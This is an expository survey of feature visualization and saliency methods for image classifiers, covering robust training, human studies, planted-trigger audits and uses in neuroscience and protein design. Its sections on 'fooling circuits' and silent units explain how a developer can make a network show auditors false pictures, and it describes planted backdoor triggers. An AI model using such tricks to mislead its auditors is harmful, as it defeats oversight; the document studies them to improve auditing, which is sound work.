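Since the plain-gradient saliency map is a picture of the input gradient, robust training changes the map as well. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) measured the effect on three image datasets: Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. It compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an extra block that blurs the activity of an early layer.

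The table shows their results for the plain gradient. Sparsity is higher when a few pixels have most of the total score. Output instability measures how much the map changes relative to the change in the logits, so lower is better. The last measure is based on ROAD, the pixel-removal test described earlier, and higher is better.

| Images and measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
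|---|---|---|---|
| **Fashion-MNIST:** accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Sparsity | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Output instability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Pixel removal | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| **CIFAR-10:** accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Sparsity | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Output instability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Pixel removal | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| **ImageNette:** accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
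| Sparsity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Output instability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Pixel removal | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser, especially on the first two collections. It also made them more stable when the researchers added random noise to the images, and blurring increased this stability further. But output instability got worse on all three collections, possibly because adversarial training reduces changes in the logits more than changes in the maps, which would raise the ratio of map change to logit change. Blurring reduced output instability, but never to the ordinary network's level, and it made almost no difference on CIFAR-10.

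The gains in faithfulness were small. Adversarial training alone improved the plain gradient's pixel-removal score only on CIFAR-10, from 0.20 to 0.23. With blurring, the score rose from 0.13 to 0.19 on ImageNette, but the score for Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST fell from 0.32 to 0.28. These scores are also hard to compare because robust and ordinary networks may respond differently to missing pixels, regardless of which map was used to select them.

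The difference was larger in people's ratings. Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate maps from 1 to 5. The average rating for whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with blurring. The average ratings for trust in the classification were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, respectively. These ratings measure how plausible the maps are, and they rose even though the networks had become less accurate.

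A clearer map from a robust network may well be faithful to that network, but someone who has to explain an ordinary classifier already in use can't substitute it, because the two rely on different features. In the problem with 10,000 weak features, the gradients of both classifiers are exactly right, although only one looks like noise.

An experiment by Srinivas and Fleuret seems to suggest otherwise. They used the gradients of their score-matched and gradient-penalised networks to choose the least important pixels for the ordinary network. Replacing these pixels hurt the ordinary network's accuracy less than replacing the ones chosen by its own gradients. The other networks' gradients may have identified pixels that contain little information for any classifier, such as plain background. This helps in deciding which pixels to remove, but it doesn't reveal what is peculiar to the ordinary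 network, including the weak features that make it easy to fool.

### Steering a diffusion model with a classifier

At each step in removing noise from a picture, a diffusion model estimates the slope of the log-probability of images at that level of noise. To make the picture show a chosen class, one can add a classifier's gradient, because Bayes' rule gives

gradient of log p(image | class) = gradient of log p(image) + gradient of log p(class | image).

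The diffusion model supplies the first term on the right, and a backward pass through the classifier supplies the second. This technique is called classifier guidance. Multiplying the second term by a larger number steers the picture more strongly towards the class. The earlier update rule for an image generator's code has the same two terms.

An ordinary classifier is a poor guide for a diffusion model because its gradient can raise the probability of the class through changes that nobody can see. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) therefore uses a robust classifier, whose gradients add visible features of the class. The diffusion model's own term keeps moving the picture towards likely images, so the result can look realistic even when the classifier's contribution alone would look like noise.

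## Whether constructed inputs explain the network

Activation maximisation shows what activates a unit most, but people usually want to know how the unit responds to ordinary photographs. Olah and colleagues argued in *Feature Visualization* that constructed pictures help explain this, because optimisation separates what causes a unit's response from what only appears alongside the cause. For example, a constructed picture might show only a dog's eye, where photographs would show the whole face.

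This argument assumes that the network processes constructed pictures and photographs in much the same way. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built networks that violate this assumption, then tested whether it holds in an ordinary network.

### Networks built to display false pictures

Geirhos and colleagues call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test data. To show that this is possible, they added a small "fooling circuit" to Inception-V1, an early ImageNet classifier. Take two units in its last layer, F for feathers and D for donuts. A separate classifier E examines the input and outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a constructed picture. Three more units combine the signals:

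B = ReLU(D − k × E)

C = ReLU(F + k × E − k)

A = B + C,

where k is larger than any activation of D or F. Suppose that k is 100, D is 3 and F is 7. For a photograph, B is 0 and C is 7, so A is 7, the same as the feather unit. For a constructed picture, B is 3 and C is 0, so A is 3, the same as the donut unit. The gradient then passes only through B. Gradient ascent on A therefore draws a donut, although A responds to feathers in photographs.

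Classifier E's task is easy because gradient ascent starts from noise and never passes through anything like a photograph. E classified 99.49% of held-out test images correctly. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the circuit for every class, which shuffled the pictures for the whole last layer. Replacing D with a filter that stored the Mona Lisa in its weights made a unit display the painting. Manipulating the pictures for the entire last layer lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 69.146% to 68.744%. On photographs of objects outside the ImageNet classes, the altered network gave the same answer as the original 98.62% of the time.

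Their second method needs no classifier. It uses "silent units", which stay at zero for every training image, and relies on the fact that gradient ascent usually produces much larger activations than photographs do. A simplified version has the output

ReLU(u) + ReLU(u + 5v − 12),

where u measures the pattern that the original unit detects and v measures a pattern chosen by the deceiver. If u + 5v never reaches 12 in a photograph, the second term is always zero there and the unit works as before. Ascent from u = 1 and v = 0 at first raises only u. Once u passes 12, the second term switches on and the gradient becomes (2, 5), so v grows two and a half times as fast as u and comes to dominate the picture.

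Geirhos and colleagues applied this method to a layer of ResNet-50. The visualizations of all 512 units in the layer then looked nearly the same, while the network's accuracy did not change. Starting the ascent from a photograph instead of noise did not prevent this. The method also worked on a robust network, but lowered its accuracy from 63.924% to 63.784%.

Like the networks that Heo and colleagues retrained to have misleading saliency maps, these networks require a developer who wants to deceive. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor who knew about a particular trick could easily detect it. In the fooling circuit, for instance, D and F still display their own pictures. Stopping ascent at a moderate activation might also avoid turning on the silent units. But the developer could then change the trick, and an auditor who knows only the standard method has no reason to suspect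 anything.

### How an ordinary network processes the pictures

The fooling circuit sends photographs and constructed pictures through different units, so Geirhos and colleagues looked for the same separation in an unmodified Inception-V1. They studied units in the last layer, each of which stands for a known class. If a constructed picture for "cat" shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

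For each layer, they computed Spearman's rank correlation between the activations produced by two images. They then put the result on a scale set by photographs:

score = (constructed − different) / (same − different).

Here "constructed" is the average correlation between a constructed picture and photographs of its class, "same" is the average for two photographs of one class, and "different" is the average for photographs of different classes. If these were 0.22, 0.30 and 0.20, the score would be 0.2. A score of 1 means that the constructed picture resembles photographs of its class as closely as they resemble each other, and a score of 0 means that it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do.

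The scores were close to zero throughout roughly the first two thirds of the network, where a constructed cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza or an aeroplane was. They rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good constructed image could differ from photographs in low-level features such as colour and texture, but they expected more similarity in the middle layers, which supposedly detect parts of objects.

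Unfamiliarity alone does not seem to explain why constructed pictures score badly in most layers. The comparison was repeated with photographs from two other collections, one of them made up of objects outside the ImageNet classes. In all but the last few layers, two photographs of the same kind of object from these collections were still far more alike than constructed pictures and ImageNet photographs.

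Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the constructed pictures do not explain how networks process natural images. The experiment supports this for the method and network they tested, but it covered only ten classes, with ten pictures for each. The correlation also compares each filter's activity position by position, which gives 802,816 values in the largest layer. A constructed picture with the right parts in unusual places could therefore have a low correlation even if it activated the right filters. Photographs of one class also vary in layout, but ImageNet photographs tend to have the main object near the centre.

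### What the highest and lowest responses determine

A better method of drawing pictures might pass this check. Geirhos and colleagues then ask what someone could learn from a perfect one, which would find the inputs with the highest and lowest activation and report both values. Even for a unit that computes a weighted sum, this may not be enough. Take two units that each receive two pixels, a and b, with values between 0 and 1:

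unit 1 = 0.99a − 0.01b + 0.01

unit 2 = 0.01a − 0.99b + 0.99.

Both units have a maximum of 1 at (1, 0) and a minimum of 0 at (0, 1), so their pictures are identical. But unit 1 depends almost entirely on a, and unit 2 almost entirely on b. At (1, 1), unit 1 outputs 0.99 and unit 2 outputs 0.01. The limits on pixel values cause this ambiguity. If the overall size of the input were limited instead, as in the experiments of Erhan and colleagues, the two units would have different pictures.

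The theorem extends this to more complicated functions. Without any pictures, one can always guess the midpoint between the highest and lowest activation and be wrong by at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues consider every possible rule for predicting activations from the two extreme inputs and their activations. They prove that for any neural network, there is another with the same extremes for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some input. The pictures therefore can't guarantee a better prediction than the midpoint, or even a correct answer about whether a new input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

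Knowing that the unit is piecewise linear, or that its output only rises as its inputs rise, doesn't help predict its activation from the extremes. For convex functions, which curve only upwards, the guaranteed error falls to a quarter of the range at best. Exact prediction is guaranteed only if the function is constant or is a straight line with a single input. If the function is known to change slowly enough, the extremes can show whether a new input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

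This is a worst-case result, like the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues about attributions. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training produces units with misleading pictures. The result also isn't a reason to prefer real photographs to constructed images, since two units can respond most strongly to the same photographs and still respond differently to other inputs.

According to the theory, simpler units should be easier to understand, and a little evidence supports this. Geirhos and colleagues took 84 units from an earlier study that had measured how well people understood them. They ran gradient ascent from photographs and measured how sharply the gradient turned. People tended to understand a unit better if its gradient turned less over the first steps, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning and understanding. A second measure, based on the whole path, showed no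 relationship.

### Whether people can predict a unit's response

Experiments with people can show how informative constructed images are for units that training really produces. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants reference images that activated a unit in Inception-V1 either strongly or very little. The references were either constructed with Olah and colleagues' method or taken from ImageNet. Participants then judged which of two new photographs activated the unit more. The constructed images did help them, which supports *Feature Visualization*.

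This task favors real photographs as references. If a unit detects fur and its reference photographs all show bears, a participant can pick out another bear without learning that the unit responds to fur. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) therefore used a task that tests causal understanding. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, each with a square covering a different part, and had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. The experiment had 323 online participants, each of whom saw only one type of reference.

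| References shown | Borowski and colleagues: choosing between photographs | Zimmermann and colleagues: choosing between covered copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |
| Constructed pictures | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |

Guessing would give 50% in both tasks. In the first task, participants were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. The advantage of photographs held for people with and without knowledge of neural networks, for units that researchers had picked out as especially easy to interpret, and when participants saw only one reference image (73% correct with photographs and 65% with constructed pictures).

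The second result is stronger evidence against the claim that optimisation isolates causes. If it did, participants should have scored highest with constructed pictures, but they scored no higher than with photographs and only seven percentage points higher than with no references. A simple rule that ignored the unit, choosing the copy whose square covered the area with less contrast, reached 63%. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the online participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

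The task had its own limits. All the squares were 90 × 90 pixels, too coarse to separate an eye from the face around it in many photographs. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two copies produced very different activations, so some questions were probably just hard. Accuracy also varied a good deal from unit to unit, so the 67% average may combine units whose pictures are quite informative with others whose pictures are nearly useless.

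These results are compatible with the theorem. A person's way of reading the pictures can work for many trained units even though it would fail for other units with the same pictures. But nobody can tell from a picture which kind of unit it belongs to.

### Finding planted flaws

The case for constructed inputs is stronger when the aim is to find a fault that nobody has seen. A saliency map can reveal a hidden trigger only if someone already has an image that contains it, while gradient ascent can start without such an image.

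*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches by planting 12 flaws in a ResNet-50. Four were triggered by small patches, such as a smiley face that made the network output "bullfrog". Four were triggered by visual styles, such as the texture of jellybeans, and four by ordinary objects, such as a fork that might make the network label a photograph "cicada". The patches worked in over 90% of test images, but the ordinary objects worked in only 31% to 43%.

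The researchers first tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained a patch. They measured how well each saliency map matched the patch's location, and most methods struggled to beat an edge detector.

They then tested nine methods of constructing inputs, none of which had access to images with the triggers. Groups of 100 people looked at ten pictures from one method for each flaw and chose the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People did much better than that with the best methods, but no method led them to the right answer more than half of the time on average. No method worked for the style triggers. Showing people the pictures from all nine methods together gave the highest score, but not by a statistically significant margin.

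Casper and colleagues conclude that the construction methods achieve more than saliency maps while needing less. They are right about what each approach needs, but their experiments don't compare the results on a common scale, because they scored saliency maps by overlap with a patch and the construction methods by people's answers. Networks also tend to learn planted triggers very strongly, so real faults may be harder to find.

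Activation maximisation in frequency space, the approach of Olah and colleagues, was among the worst of the construction methods that Casper and colleagues tested. It did much better when a small network drew the picture, which amounts to using a different prior. Pictures of units inside the network were less useful than pictures of the output, even though the researchers had chosen the inner units that raised that output most. Two of the leading methods used an image generator to make a patch that changed the network's output when pasted into photographs. These methods test the patch on real images during optimisation, which ordinary activation maximisation does not do. The results therefore don't contradict those of Geirhos and colleagues, and they suggest this kind of testing as one way to improve the pictures.

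### The cat and car neuron

The poor results for inner units may mean that networks spread each concept over many units. For years, the best-known evidence for this was a unit in Inception-V1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers explained such cases with superposition, the idea that a network with too few units uses the same units for unrelated concepts.

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped produce the original findings. He now thinks the network's architecture overloaded its later layers and weak tools made the result look worse than it was. Almost none of the units in Inception-V1's last layer had seemed easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the network's size and training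 data unchanged, he considers 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret.

The tools Nick Cammarata criticises include activation maximisation. According to 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on his essay, he found that gradient ascent takes shortcuts to high activations. ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs that the constructed pictures pick up traces of whiskers and fur, which people then mistake for what the unit detects. His team adjusted the penalties to keep the ascent close to the activations that real images produce, and looked at what lowers each unit's activation as well as what raises it. They found that the cat and car unit detects V shapes, including foxes' faces, flames and jets of water from a fireboat, and that round shapes lower its activation.

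Cammarata therefore agrees with Geirhos and colleagues that the older pictures activated networks in ways that photographs do not. They disagree about whether this can be fixed. The layer-by-layer comparison would be a natural test of Cammarata's new pictures, since his method is designed to produce the similarity that the comparison measures. However, keeping the ascent close to real images is itself a strong prior, and strong priors can hide whatever excites a unit only in unnatural images.

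The essay is explicitly a working hypothesis, and other researchers are divided on it. In *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University describes it as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models. Cammarata warns that his percentages depend on where one draws the line between one concept and several. They also measure whether people find a unit's behaviour easy to describe, and an easy description, such as "cats and cars", can be wrong.

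### Hypotheses and proof

On its own, a constructed input proves only that the network gives a particular output for that input. This is enough to show that a classifier can be fooled. Any claim about how the network handles photographs needs separate evidence, so Geirhos and colleagues recommend constructed images for exploration but not for confirmation.

Constructed pictures can be useful for exploration even if the ideas they suggest are often wrong, because a wrong idea wastes only the time needed to test it. Mordvintsev and colleagues obtained pictures of dumbbells with arms attached from their classifier, which suggests that it relies on the arm. Anyone can test this by showing the network dumbbells without arms and arms without dumbbells. The V-shape hypothesis is also testable, since it predicts a strong response to V shapes in photographs that contain no cats or cars. If the prediction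 holds for new photographs, the claim no longer depends on the constructed picture that suggested it.

One method from Casper and colleagues constructs a patch that fools the network, then searches a collection of real images for those that produce similar activity inside the network. It keeps the ones that also fool the network when pasted into a photograph. These real images have a measured effect, and people can describe them more easily than synthetic patterns. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* describes mapping those layers using constructed images, real images and each unit's connections to the layers before and after it. It still treats many of its categories as conveniences.

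Realistic constructed pictures also need testing. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. A constructed picture of a cow on grass could pass their layer-by-layer check even if the unit responded only to the grass.

The riskiest use of constructed inputs is to show that a network has no hidden fault. Nguyen and colleagues proposed including activation maximisation in the test-beds for AI applications, where it could be useful for finding faults that other tests miss. But an auditor learns little from pictures that look harmless. The search may have missed the trigger, as every method missed the style triggers in Casper and colleagues' experiment, or the developer may have added a circuit that hides it.

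## Constructed inputs for brains, people and molecules

Sometimes the network is a model of something else, such as a brain cell or a molecule. A neuroscientist can train a network to predict how a brain cell responds to pictures, construct the picture that should excite the cell most, and show it to the animal. Protein designers work in a similar way with molecules. This adds a new way to fail, because an input can have the intended effect on the network but little effect on the real cell or molecule. Researchers can check for this directly by testing the input on the real thing.

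### Pictures for single neurons

In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) constructed images to control activity in V4, an intermediate area in the pathway that monkeys use to recognise objects. They modelled this pathway with a deep network and followed the network's gradients to raise the predicted activity of chosen recording sites. The images pushed those sites beyond their natural levels of activity. The researchers could also control sites in a population fairly independently, though they called the method "not yet perfect".

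In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) showed 5,000 natural images to each of five awake mice and recorded over 2,000 neurons per mouse in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process what the eyes see. Overnight, they trained a convolutional network to predict the neurons' responses and chose 150 neurons whose responses it predicted reasonably well. For each one, they ran gradient ascent from a random image to increase its predicted response, then showed the resulting image to the mouse over the following days while recording from the same neuron.

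An experiment in one mouse compared each constructed image with the best of 5,000 new natural images, cropped to match it in size and position. Of the 150 neurons, 114 responded more strongly to the constructed image, and the difference was statistically significant for 52 of them. Another 11 neurons responded significantly more strongly to the natural image. When the natural images were left uncropped, 102 neurons responded more strongly to the constructed ones. A larger collection might have contained natural images that produced stronger responses. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, a 2025 study of macaques, screened 1.2 million photographs to find the ones that most activated V4 neurons.

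The network's predictions for the constructed images had an average correlation of 0.68 with the measured responses. Many of the images contained corners, checkerboards or curved strokes instead of the striped patches that standard theories predict for this area. Walker and colleagues also used the images as linear filters, but these filters predicted the neurons' responses less well than those from a simple linear model. Knowing what excites a neuron most therefore doesn't tell us how it responds to other inputs, and Geirhos and colleagues proved the same for artificial units.

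*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) used a model to vary a neuron's best image while keeping the neuron's response high. Control images made with random changes produced only 55% as much activity, even though they were closer to the best image pixel by pixel. The model had therefore captured some of the changes that can be made to an image while keeping a real neuron's response high.

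Researchers can't backpropagate through a living brain, but they can also search for images using its measured responses directly. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) did this in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, recording from the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the object-recognition pathway, in six macaques. An image generator produced 40 pictures, each from a code of 4,096 numbers. After showing the pictures to a monkey, the researchers kept the ten codes that had produced the most firing and made 30 new ones by mixing and mutating the more successful codes. They repeated this for up to 250 generations, which took one to three hours.

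The strongest response to constructed images was significantly higher than the strongest response to natural images in 24 of 46 experiments, and significantly lower in one. For one neuron that responded well to monkeys' faces and bodies, the search repeatedly produced a brown shape topped by a smaller, pinkish one with dark spots. Another site responded slightly more to photographs of a person who visited the animals every day in a protective mask and gown.

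This method doesn't use a model of the neuron, so it can't exploit a model's errors, but it is limited to images the generator can produce. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026) therefore searched with two generators in parallel, using the same neuron to guide both. Each search also takes hours of recording, whereas Walker and colleagues could prepare images for 150 neurons overnight.

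### Steering several sites at once

In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) slightly altered ordinary photographs to try to raise the activity of chosen sites in macaque IT without affecting the others. Their model was a robust ResNet-50 with an extra layer fitted to about ten sites in each experiment, using responses to at least 10,000 photographs.

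Let Δ be the list of changes in activity at n sites, and u a list of length 1 that gives the intended direction of change. The two quantities of interest are

intended effect = Δ · u

side effect = ‖Δ − (Δ · u)u‖ / √(n − 1).

If only the first of three sites is targeted, a change of (3, 0.6, −0.8) has an intended effect of 3 and a side effect of about 0.7. The researchers typically took 5,000 gradient steps per photograph to increase the intended effect, and they heavily penalized any predicted side effect above a small limit.

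One site's responses to 50 unaltered photographs ranged from 54 to 294 spikes per second, and the altered versions raised its average to 514. Another site reached an average of 152, within its natural range of 27 to 164. In four experiments on combinations of sites, the intended effect was typically 2.7 standard deviations of a site's normal responses, about two and a half times the side effect.

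The model predicted larger intended effects and smaller side effects than the monkeys' brains showed, but it was better at predicting which combinations of sites would be easiest to activate. The method also worked on sequences of image crops that imitated eye movements across a scene, where the intended effect was 2.9 standard deviations.

### What people report seeing

Researchers have also applied activation maximisation to models of the human brain. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (Shinkle and Lescroart, 2025) used linear regression on several layers of Inception V3 to predict fMRI responses, which measure brain activity indirectly in small blocks of tissue called voxels. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) used an evolutionary search to find images that raise the predicted response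 of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. Raising the predicted response shows control over the model, but a brain scan is needed to show whether the images affect the amygdala itself.

The test is simpler for behaviour. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used gradients to alter photographs, then showed each photograph for a fifth of a second in tests with 119 people. The participants chose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. The size of an alteration was the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all 150,528 pixel values, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1. By this measure, two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and people can still recognise objects after random changes of up to about 30.

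When changes of size 30 were designed using a robust network, people no longer chose the original category in about 90% of responses. When the changes were aimed at a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes of the same size designed using an ordinary network had almost no effect, because its gradients don't add features that people recognise. Changes typically had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's responses as much as those of a second robust network.

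These changes are small compared with the distance between two photographs, but they may still be visible. A change of 30 spread evenly over the image alters each value by about 0.077, or 20 brightness levels out of 255. That is about 12 times the average distortion in the photographs that Szegedy and colleagues altered to fool a network. Someone who reports a cat may be describing cat-like features now visible in the picture.

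People can also disagree about the same image. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) constructs images near the boundary between a network's categories, on the hypothesis that people will disagree about them too. It reports using limited behavioural data to align networks with individual differences in perception. This could help explain why people see things differently, but could also make it easier to tailor an image to one person.

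### Helping people learn categories

Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) used similar alterations in *L-WISE* to help people classify images. They changed each image to raise a robust network's logit for the correct class, which exaggerates the features that the network associates with that class. This raised people's accuracy from 75% to 84% on photographs of animals shown for 17 milliseconds. Three standard methods of enhancing images had no significant effect.

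They then taught novices to recognise four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion or two kinds of colon tissue. In the first six of eight training blocks, participants saw images that the network rated as easy, altered to exaggerate the correct category. The images gradually became harder and the alterations fainter. The final test used randomly chosen, unaltered images.

Compared with ordinary training, the method increased participants' accuracy above chance by 58% for moths, 72% for skin lesions and 33% for colon tissue. Participants also finished the same number of training trials in 20% to 23% less time. The table shows final accuracy for the full method and for parts of it in the first two tasks, where guessing would give 25%.

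| Training | Moths | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 38% |
| Altered images, with alterations fading | 58% | 45% |
| Altered images in shuffled order | 53% | 39% |
| Easier images, with difficulty rising | 49% | 44% |
| Easier images in shuffled order | 58% | 45% |
| Full method | 60% | 47% |

Learners taught with the full method were not significantly more accurate than those taught with fading alterations alone or with easier images in shuffled order. A teacher could therefore get much of the benefit by choosing suitable photographs, without altering them.

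The alterations could also teach people the network's mistakes. Talbot and colleagues noticed that strong enhancement made benign moles all look like smooth, uniform blobs, which hides how much real moles vary. Their skin-lesion images came mostly from people with pale skin, and they warn that enhancement might make every melanoma look more like melanoma on pale skin. Doctors trained on enhanced images could become worse at recognising melanoma on darker skin. Testing them on images from the same collection would probably miss the problem, because few of those images show darker skin.

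### Proteins that bind to a target

Many medicines work by attaching to a particular protein in the body. *One-shot Design of Functional Protein Binders with BindCraft* (Pacesa, Nickel et al., 2025) introduced BindCraft, which designs new proteins that attach to a chosen target. BindCraft relies on AlphaFold2, a network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence.

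BindCraft starts with a random sequence and uses AlphaFold2 to predict how its protein would fold and fit against the target. A loss measures how far the prediction is from a good design, taking into account AlphaFold2's confidence and the contacts between the two proteins. As *Structural T-Cell Receptor Analysis in the Age of Machine Learning* (2026) explains, BindCraft then uses the gradient of this loss to improve the sequence step by step, much as activation maximisation does with an image.

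A sequence that scores well might still be a false hit. *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design* (2026) describes the checks that follow:

- A second network redesigns the parts of the protein that don't touch the target, mainly to make it easier to produce and more soluble.
- A version of AlphaFold2 that was never trained on complexes of several proteins predicts the structure again. The design must pass two confidence thresholds, and its position on the target must roughly match the original prediction.
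- The program also rejects designs that lack a defined structure or make too few contacts with the target.

The *BindCraft* preprint (2025) reports that between 10% and 100% of the designs bound to their targets in the laboratory, without the need to screen large numbers of candidates. In *Behind the Paper*, the researchers recall that they first tested designs on PD-L1, a protein that helps some tumours evade the immune system, and that seven of nine bound. Pacesa and colleagues also designed proteins that reduced the binding of IgE, the antibody behind many allergies, to a birch allergen in samples from patients.

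The filters are not fully independent of the optimisation. In *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* (2023), checking designs with AlphaFold2 or a similar network raised success rates nearly tenfold, but those designs came from a different, energy-based method. BindCraft optimises a sequence with one version of AlphaFold2 and checks it with another, and the two may share some errors. *Fast and Ultra-Capable Protein Design* (2026) mentions a hypothesis that methods like BindCraft do well partly because they optimise for much the same thing as the filter measures. This makes passing the filter weaker evidence that a design will work, but it can't explain the laboratory results, because those experiments test whether the real protein binds.

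### When the optimiser exploits the model's errors

Choosing inputs by their predicted effect favours those whose effect the model overestimates. Suppose a prediction is the sum of the true response and an unrelated error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. An image with a predicted response 6 units above average will then have an expected true response only 3 units above average. Gradient ascent can make the problem worse by moving to images unlike any the model was trained on.

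In a simulation, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues replaced the monkey with units from their own network and fitted the model to those units as they would to real neurons. The ratio of intended effect to side effect was only a fifth of what the model predicted, even with as much fitting data as all of ImageNet. The model and the simulated monkey shared the same network, so small errors in the fit were enough to cause the shortfall. With real brains, there are other possible causes, such as differences between animals.

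A saliency map can't reveal such errors if it comes from the same model. Suppose a model predicts a neuron's response as a + 5b, where a and b are two pixels, but the real neuron responds only to a. A gradient step of (0.1, 0.5) raises the prediction by 2.6 and the real response by 0.1. Multiplying the gradient by the change in each pixel attributes 96% of the predicted increase to b. The map repeats the error that produced the image because it is faithful to the model. Changing only b and recording the neuron again would expose the error.

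A separately trained model can catch some errors before the experiment, but models with similar designs or training data may make the same errors. The final test has to use the real neuron, person or molecule, with controls. Walker and colleagues used natural images as controls, and the 2026 mouse study used random changes.

### Influencing people without their knowledge

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo warn that their findings could help malicious actors subtly disrupt people's perception without their consent. The monkey study adds to this concern because its changes were nearly imperceptible to the researchers but strongly affected neurons. They suggest that augmented-reality glasses or ordinary screens could one day deliver such changes to people, and also hope for beneficial uses.

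There are good reasons to doubt that anyone could do this soon. The monkey experiments required implanted electrodes and about 20,000 image presentations to fit each model, and they controlled around ten recording sites in an area with roughly 10 million neurons. The model predicted that no single pattern would work on every photograph, so glasses would have to compute a new alteration each time the wearer's gaze moved. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues didn't test whether the changes affected what the monkeys perceived or did.

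These obstacles apply much less to the experiment on people's category choices. It needed no brain recordings, and the robust networks had learned only from labelled photographs. Anyone with a suitable network could alter a batch of 100 images in advance in about five minutes. The effect also changed little as viewing time varied from 100 to 800 milliseconds. But the experiment tested only quick choices among nine categories, and it gave no evidence that altered images can change people's beliefs or decisions.

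Consent and independent ethical review protect participants in experiments like these, and both the 2023 study and *L-WISE* had review-board approval. Outside the laboratory, people would at least need to know when someone has altered an image to influence them. Experiments could measure how easily people notice the alterations by showing them an original and an altered photograph side by side and asking which one was altered. Hidden influence is less of a concern if people can reliably spot changes large enough to affect their answers.
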